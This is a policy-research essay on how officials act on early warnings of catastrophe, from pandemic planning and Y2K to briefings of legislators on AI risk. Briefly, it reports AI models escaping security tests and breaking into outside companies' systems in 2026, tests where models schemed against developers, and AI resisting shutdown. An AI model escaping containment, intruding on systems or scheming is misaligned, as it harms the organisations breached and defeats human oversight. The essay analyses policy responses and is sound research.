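In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read an advance copy of *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, he gave the book to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her, "this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy." Time noted that he recommended it to reporters in September while they were questioning him about the slow response to Hurricane Katrina.

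Experts agreed that another influenza pandemic would come, but did not know when or which virus would cause it. The leading candidate was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half of the 120 or so people known to have caught it. On 1 November Bush called it "still primarily an animal disease", and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. CIDRAP's *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) reports that $5 billion of this was for vaccines and drugs, and the rest was for purposes such as detecting outbreaks abroad and helping states plan.

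The health department and the Senate were already working on the problem. The department had published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, and the Senate had voted for about $8 billion of its own a few days before Bush's speech. The book probably explains Bush's personal interest, which may explain why the strategy covered the whole government instead of the health department alone. Barry also testified at the U.S. Senate hearing *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2005), the day after the speech. Congress then provided $6.1 billion in two stages, most of what Bush had asked for.

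Funding followed the reading in less than six months, far faster than in the climate case. Vaccine spending harmed no industry and brought money to one, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown that a president who seems unprepared suffers politically.

Keeping the preparations going was harder. If a pandemic like that of 1918 comes once a century on average, the chance of one in any year is about 1 per cent. A president who serves eight years pays for the masks every year but has about a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of never facing such a pandemic. During the milder influenza pandemic of 2009, the government handed out about 85 million of the close-fitting masks that health workers use from the national stockpile, and never fully replaced them. A plan to develop cheap ventilators failed after a larger company bought the contractor. Federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments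 fell by about a quarter between the early 2000s and 2019.

Officials knew about some of these weaknesses. From January to August 2019 the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus back from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, and found that the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. The players in Dark Winter had argued over similar questions 18 years earlier. Officials had little time to fix anything, because the first American case of Covid-19 came three months after the draft report. In March 2020 the health department said the stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country would need in a full pandemic.

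Covid-19 has killed more than 1.1 million Americans. Business Insider accused President Donald Trump of ignoring or contradicting almost all of Bush's advice. Trump did play down the danger in early 2020, but the masks had been missing since 2009, so earlier presidents and Congress share the blame.

A pandemic did come, as warned, but it was caused by a coronavirus, and H5N1 has still not spread widely among people. Stockpiled influenza drugs were useless against Covid-19, but other preparations were more useful. Planners working on Bush's strategy had studied how closing schools and cancelling gatherings slowed the 1918 influenza, and states used those measures in 2020. A federal agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop medical countermeasures helped pay for the Covid-19 vaccines. Some people are probably alive because of what the government did after 2005, but nobody has a good estimate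 of how many.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so their programs might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid bank card. The programmer Bob Bemer began publishing warnings in the early 1970s, but few organisations acted until the mid-1990s, when the date was close and consultants began to predict failures of electricity, banking and air traffic control. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about the problem in July 1996, and in February 1998 Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate the government's repairs.

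The federal government spent more than $8 billion preparing for Y2K, and the Commerce Department estimated total US spending at about $100 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy-satellite data for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave about 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results.

Koskinen and many programmers say that little went wrong because they had repaired the systems. The economist John Quiggin disagrees. He argues that Italy, South Korea and other countries that did much less had few serious failures, as did small businesses and schools that ignored the problem. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that American and British companies had already corrected.

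Both sides are probably right about different systems. Programmers found and fixed real errors in banks' and governments' software, some of which would have stopped payments. But Quiggin's comparison strongly suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, and the predictions of general collapse were almost certainly too strong. Many companies tested and replaced harmless equipment partly because their lawyers feared lawsuits.

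The dispute has lasted even though this warning was unusually easy to check. Everyone knew the date of the danger, and programmers could test a computer by setting its clock forward. A government that acts against a less definite risk and then sees no catastrophe will have even more trouble finding out whether it prevented one.

### What the cases have in common, and what they leave out

In the table, lead time runs from the first warning that reached a president or, for recombinant DNA, from the scientists' letter of 1973.

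| Case | Lead time | Expert agreement at the time | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 6 years to the first bombs | Agreed that a chain reaction was likely; doubted that a bomb was practical | Small committee within weeks; large programme after about 2 years | The United States built the bomb; the German one never came close |
| Recombinant DNA | No known disaster | Disagreed about whether there was any serious danger | Moratorium after 1 year; NIH guidelines after 3 | Research continued safely; the NIH relaxed the rules |
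| Climate change | 23 years to Hansen's testimony | Agreed on the direction; size uncertain by a factor of three | Research at once; treaty after 27 years | Better science; emissions kept rising |
| Pandemics | 14 years to Covid-19 | Agreed that one would come; did not know when or which virus | Strategy and money within a year | Some lasting gains; masks and other supplies ran short |

Governments tended to act sooner when the first step placed little burden on the people who had to approve it, as with a pause in some experiments, a small committee and a vaccine budget. Expert agreement does not predict how quickly they acted. Biologists agreed on little in 1974 but had guidelines two years later. Climate scientists agreed on a good deal by 1979, yet it took another 13 years to get a treaty, and it had no emissions limits. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask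 what an early warning would require an official to do before asking how many experts endorse it.

A more serious limitation is how such cases are chosen. AI Impacts, a research group that collects examples of early action against risks, first asks how well each case fits the category and then whether the action succeeded. This method is sensible, but it can only cover cases that somebody remembers. Szilard is remembered because the bomb worked, whereas a physicist who warned a minister in 1939 about a weapon that turned out to be impossible would probably have been forgotten.

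Suppose governments receive 100 early warnings, of which ten come true (these figures are invented). Historians remember nine of those ten, but only five of the 90 false alarms. Of the 14 remembered warnings, 64 per cent came true, compared with 10 per cent of all warnings. An official who relied on the remembered cases would take the next warning far more seriously than she should.

Forgetting can also make officials too doubtful of warnings. If a warning leads to a cheap repair and the disaster never comes, people may forget it too, or remember it as a false alarm, as many do with the year 2000 problem. The famous cases therefore can't show how often early warnings are right, or how often acting on them is worthwhile. They also all come from the United States, a rich country with excellent scientists and a president who could find the money.

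A fairer test would start with warnings written before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could, for example, draw a random sample of the Office of Technology Assessment's 750 documents, list the dangers each one described, and find out what Congress did about each danger and whether it occurred.

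## What officials now know about catastrophic AI risk, and what briefings achieved

Warnings about advanced AI would belong in such a sample, since nobody knows yet whether they will come true. Researchers can already study what officials have heard about the danger and what they did next, although much of the evidence comes from people who want officials to worry about it.

### What Congress has heard

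In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. He found them curious and without settled views, and many wanted to see his regulatory ideas drafted as a short bill. He thought the meetings had mostly got staff to think more about AI risk and rank it higher among their AI priorities. Someone who had tried similar work in Washington since 2018 was less hopeful, because staff are good at appearing to listen and many other visitors want their own issues prioritised. Wasil also listed superintelligence among other dangers without emphasising it, so his meetings are weak evidence of how staff would have reacted to a warning of catastrophe.

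*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post from January 2026, used one AI model to search for public statements about AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

The post lists 21 legislators who take AGI seriously. A third of them (seven) talked mainly or only about losing a race with China, which is a different danger from the one campaigners describe.

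The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them. A reader who works in policy added that a member can speak well about a danger and still vote against every bill that addresses it. At best, the scores measure the awareness that members choose to show.

They also go out of date quickly. On 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many members openly worried about Mythos. Representative Eli Crane, who is not among the 21, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, one of the experts, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should fund serious research on AI safety.

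### What security practitioners believe

There is better evidence about what people who work on national security believe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government.

| Question | Answers |
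|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80 per cent expected them by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 per cent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 per cent |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 per cent of respondents chose 10 per cent or more; most chose less |
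| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority chose less than 1 per cent |

These are not typical officials. The institute recruited them through professional networks and recommendations from the officials themselves, and more than 93 per cent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important issue.

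The respondents evidently did not think that losing control of AI would usually lead to mass death. They thought a catastrophe was much less likely than a loss of control, even though the question about catastrophe covered a longer period. An official who heard only that security experts see a one-in-three chance of losing control might easily assume they expect a disaster.

The institute's own summaries omit some of these qualifications. The report's foreword claims that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents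 were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 per cent, so most of them thought it would probably not happen.

The survey is good evidence of awareness and belief in this group, but its findings on the government's capacity are less encouraging. Many respondents wrote that the government lacked technical experts and could not test AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them.

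### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best-documented effort to educate policymakers early about AI. One of its advisers, Leticia García Martínez, began briefing parliamentarians in late 2024, when the group had no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of those she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop the project.

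A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez starts with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and she shows the parliamentarian the signatories' names. She then explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She also describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers. At the end she asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's own statement.

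She begins with the list of names because, she admits, a campaigner lacks the authority to make the claim convincingly. This is a sensible answer to the problem the veteran faced in Camp and colleagues' experiment, where legislators seemed to discount what a campaigner told them. But a parliamentarian who signs because Nobel Prize winners did may have learned little about the argument.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them directly to parliamentarians. She says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that as supporters began introducing their colleagues. This fits the evidence that legislators take cues from one another. She also credits visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes,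 and the pace of AI development.

lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The total may have grown more slowly after that. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave it as "more than 125" on 30 July, though ControlAI may simply have stopped updating the figure or moved on to other requests.

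In May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the statement. A year later, lgonza reported a rate of about 48.5 per cent among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. The briefings may have improved, but later meetings often came through supporters' introductions, so the politicians were probably easier to persuade. The rate also leaves out everyone who never agreed to a meeting, so, as with the Brazilian mayors, the gain per invitation must be smaller than the gain per meeting.

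The rate also doesn't explain all the signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of 160 is about 78. Some of those meetings were follow-ups, so probably more than 40 of the 125 supporters signed without first being persuaded in a meeting. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the rest may have signed because a colleague had.

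### What a signature shows

Signing the statement is weaker evidence of a lawmaker's views than García Martínez suggests in calling a public stance a verifiable signal that the lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. The statement says that scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, but signatories don't have to say how likely they think extinction is, so a parliamentarian could sign while thinking it very unlikely. Signatories also agree that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

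Signing may still have taken some courage. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". The first supporters could not point to colleagues who had already signed, so their signatures are probably better evidence of belief than later ones.

The briefings did not always leave parliamentarians able to act on what they had heard. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now tries to mention possible next steps earlier in the conversation. That should help, but parliamentarians who know which amendment to support still need to learn what it would prevent.

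### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, or faster. Besides their ties to ControlAI, they use the comparison to argue that donors should give it more money.

The nine campaigns counted different things. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups, which is a weaker commitment. Four of the eight sought signatures from MPs, so comparing the number of MPs each recruited per year is fairer. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters, roughly 46 people, are MPs.

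| Campaign | Request | MPs | Period | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulate the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Support a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Hold a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Oppose net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
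| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Pass a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI was in the middle. It looks faster in lgonza's version because that total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. lgonza also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024, which would lower ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year. The table also contradicts lgonza's claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign, at least for staff working on Parliament.

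lgonza's best reply is that the other campaigns started with more familiar subjects. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched, and 61 per cent of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. Few MPs had thought about superintelligence at all. Keeping pace with Zero Hour under those conditions is impressive, even if it does not show that the briefings will change the law. The Big Ask got its law in 2008, but it also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

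### From signatures to a bill

Some parliamentarians did more than sign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record, Lord Fairfax opened the first by citing a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that autonomous AI might evade human control. ControlAI was therefore not the only source of the concern. In the second debate a speaker cited the Warnock committee, which proposed limits on research with human embryos long before the science required them, as a precedent for early regulation. The speaker had probably begun to think about remedies.

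Ministers were aware of the subject too. The minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In February 2026, Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and referred her to the work of the AI Security Institute. Neither answer shows that the government had made the risk a higher priority.

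On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, while about 46 had signed the statement by May. Fewer people usually take a more demanding step, and co-sponsoring was more demanding at least in that it meant supporting a specific power.

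Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The bill would ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities, restrict the inputs needed to build them, and require the government to seek an international ban. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

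The government refused. Private members' bills rarely become law without its support. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Sobel has clearly given the risk some priority, since he has put parliamentary time and public credibility into it. Because ControlAI wrote the text, the bill is weaker evidence that he or its other supporters could judge a rival proposal.

### What one public event did to beliefs

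None of this evidence shows how much a briefing changes a person's estimate of the risk. The nearest measurement comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people at a public book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote, and then answered objections from Greg Kestin and questions from the audience.

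About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent afterwards. The 20-point rise overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average rose by about 6 percentage points.

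People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but that group is too small to support a conclusion.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5 per cent median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. (Only the Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.) Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, he had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again months later. The result therefore shows a short-term change in belief, which may not have lasted long enough to count as learning.

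Most parliamentarians resemble the newcomers more than the experts, so a briefing probably raises some of their estimates too. It may also make them overconfident. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour spent mainly with one advocate.

### What officials did after the incidents

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI models had escaped from one of its security tests and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

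The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, it harmed a particular company, it suggested that worse could follow, and most legislators learned of it when the public did. But it did not dominate the news at first. Baroness Berger told Ahmed she could not believe how far down her news feed she had to scroll to find it.

Officials began by asking for information. By 3 August a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to keep its records. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned investigation. Such requests take little effort, but officials could learn from the answers if someone in their offices can interpret them.

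In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill.

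Coxon's resignation was closer to a warning than to a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it harmed nobody. The warning came from an insider who had given up his job. If legislators discount people who want something from them, they may have found Coxon easier to trust than a campaigner or a company. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, also credits the resignation with making lawmakers "wake up" to the threat. This is a significant concession, because ControlAI's staff had already briefed well over a hundred lawmakers.

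But the senators had other reasons to act. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules that week, and the midterm elections were two months away. Representative Bill Foster, who wants a select committee on AI, said voters regularly named AI among their most important issues.

The events also led to more briefings. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed session for members of both parties with three speakers, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. Six days later President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so in Hall's terms it adds a weak new instrument without changing the government's goals.

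In Britain, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister calling for the United Nations to intervene, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed another emergency shutdown power. The government rejected both the shutdown power and Sobel's ban. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

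### Separating briefings from events

The incidents disclosed in July cannot have caused the 125 signatures, the Lords debates or the March amendment, which all came earlier. Sobel's bill came after the disclosures, but he had worked with ControlAI on the amendment in March, and García Martínez wrote in February that the group was already making the case for a ban. The briefings probably supplied a proposal and a willing sponsor, while the incidents and Coxon's resignation drew more attention to both. This roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, except that the British government has so far declined to take the opportunity.

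The American evidence suggests that events can attract attention without such a large campaign. By May 2026, ControlAI had briefed only 18 members of Congress and staff in just over 90 offices, yet leading senators were negotiating a bill four months later. But other groups and the AI companies were also briefing Congress, so the offices ControlAI hadn't reached may still have been briefed.

Researchers could measure the two effects by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators before and after an event. For example, they could count the share of MPs in each group who ask a question about superintelligence during a six-month period.

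| | Six months before the event | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Not briefed | 2% | 12% |
| Briefed | 10% | 35% |

The briefing alone adds 8 percentage points, and the event alone adds 10. If the two effects were additive, 20 per cent of the briefed MPs would ask a question after the event (2 + 8 + 10). The actual figure is 35 per cent, so the other 15 points come from the combination, perhaps because briefed MPs understood the event better or had a proposal ready. If both groups had ended at 12 per cent, the briefings would only have led some MPs to ask questions earlier.

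Official records of debates and questions would supply the counts. Comparing briefed MPs with others is harder, because the MPs ControlAI briefed had agreed to a meeting and may have been more interested from the start. Cue-taking would also blur the comparison, as it does in the experiments with state legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of events, because it closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure. The institute could ask the same 111 people the same questions again.

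ControlAI could run a better test in Germany, where its work is at an earlier stage. It could draw lots to decide which legislators to contact first, then compare everyone it had invited, whether or not they accepted, with everyone still waiting. If another incident occurred before ControlAI had contacted all the legislators, researchers could see how each group responded.

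## What officials can be told while experts disagree

A trial in Germany could show whether ControlAI's briefings change what legislators do, but not what a briefer should say. Suppose a legislator asks an aide for one paragraph on when experts expect AI to match people and how dangerous they think it will be. In an afternoon, the aide finds four dates (2027, 2042, 2050 and 2098) and two estimates of the chance of disaster (10 per cent and 21 per cent). All six figures come from work published in 2026, but each is an answer to a different question.

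### Where the figures come from

The year 2050 comes from a standing panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance each of 2039 or earlier and 2065 or later.

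Multiplying the panel's two median answers, 0.8 and 0.5, gives only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough because the medians come from separate questions. An aide who wrote that experts expect AGI by 2050 would be overstating the panel's view.

Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, describes the latest AI Impacts survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the framing of a question can change the answers substantially. The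 answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The 2027 forecast is for a different event, an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, faster each time. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly. One of the group's milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

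Much of this disagreement is real, since people who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 are unlikely to think AGI will take until 2050. But the two forecasts could both be right, because an AI could be excellent at AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer at law.

The groups also differ in who belongs to them. In 2023, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues. About one in ten replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The AI Futures Project is a small group already known for expecting rapid progress.

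Forecasts also come with conditions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous AI Impacts survey, in which respondents forecast AI progress assuming that science would continue undisrupted. An official can't use such dates to predict what would happen if governments intervened.

Better definitions would not remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

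### What the 10 and 21 per cent measure

The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey is a 10 per cent chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median was 5 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. One of his readers adds that some low estimates probably assume governments will restrict the technology, in which case they are not an argument against restricting it.

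The 21 per cent comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

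In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Because definitions vary this much, the gap between the 21 per cent and the AI Impacts figure doesn't show that the Delphi experts are twice as worried.

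The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and gave the most likely, AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.5 per cent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced these estimates to a single 10 per cent chance. By the experts' estimates, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than 21.5 per cent, and it could be far higher. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But the risks are probably linked, since one AI system could cause several of these harms, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

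### Timing, severity and mechanism

A single percentage also combines uncertainty about when a capability will arrive, how much harm it would do, and whether the feared mechanism works at all. Experts may disagree about any of these. For example, an engineer and a theorist might each tell a minister, for different reasons, that the chance of a severe AI disaster within ten years is about 5 per cent (an invented figure).

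| | Capable AI arrives within ten years | The mechanism works, if it arrives | The harm is severe, if the mechanism works | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5.4% |
| Theorist | 10% | 90% | 60% | 5.4% |

Three years later, a company releases AI of the kind they had in mind. The engineer's estimate is now 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6) and the theorist's is 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). A minister who had heard only "5 per cent" from both would not understand why they now disagree. She also would not have known that an experiment on the mechanism might have helped her more than another forecast of when such AI would arrive.

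The appropriate response depends on what is uncertain. If experts disagree mainly about timing, officials can make preparations that will stay useful until they are needed, such as drafting a law or training staff. Uncertainty about severity affects how much protection to buy, as it did with smallpox vaccine. If nobody knows whether the mechanism is real, officials can fund research and testing before they commit to anything expensive.

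The Delphi experts gave substantial weight to both moderate and catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about the size of the harm rather than whether any would occur. There is more doubt about the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, and the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether one is possible.

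Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found a similar division over extinction. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control.

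Many of the experts did not know the standard arguments. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

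Differences in familiarity probably explain only a little of the disagreement. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent (0.23²) of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about the subject. Reading a passage about AI risk during the survey barely changed anyone's views. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

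In Field's survey, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. An official who hears an expert call the risk overstated should therefore ask whether the expert would still do something about it.

### The case against giving a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good record, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

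An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Nothing in the past closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is evidence of whether anyone can build such a system or keep control of it. A good theory can make up for a lack of cases, but nobody has a theory of AI comparable to what scientists know about asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur.

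A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln(*p*) if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of one in a million. Alice says 1 per cent, Bob says one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Alice's score is about 0.01 worse than Bob's. Then Alice gives an election result an 80 per cent chance, Bob gives it 79 per cent, and it happens. Alice gains about 0.013 on Bob, which is more than she lost by overstating the chance of disaster ten-thousandfold.

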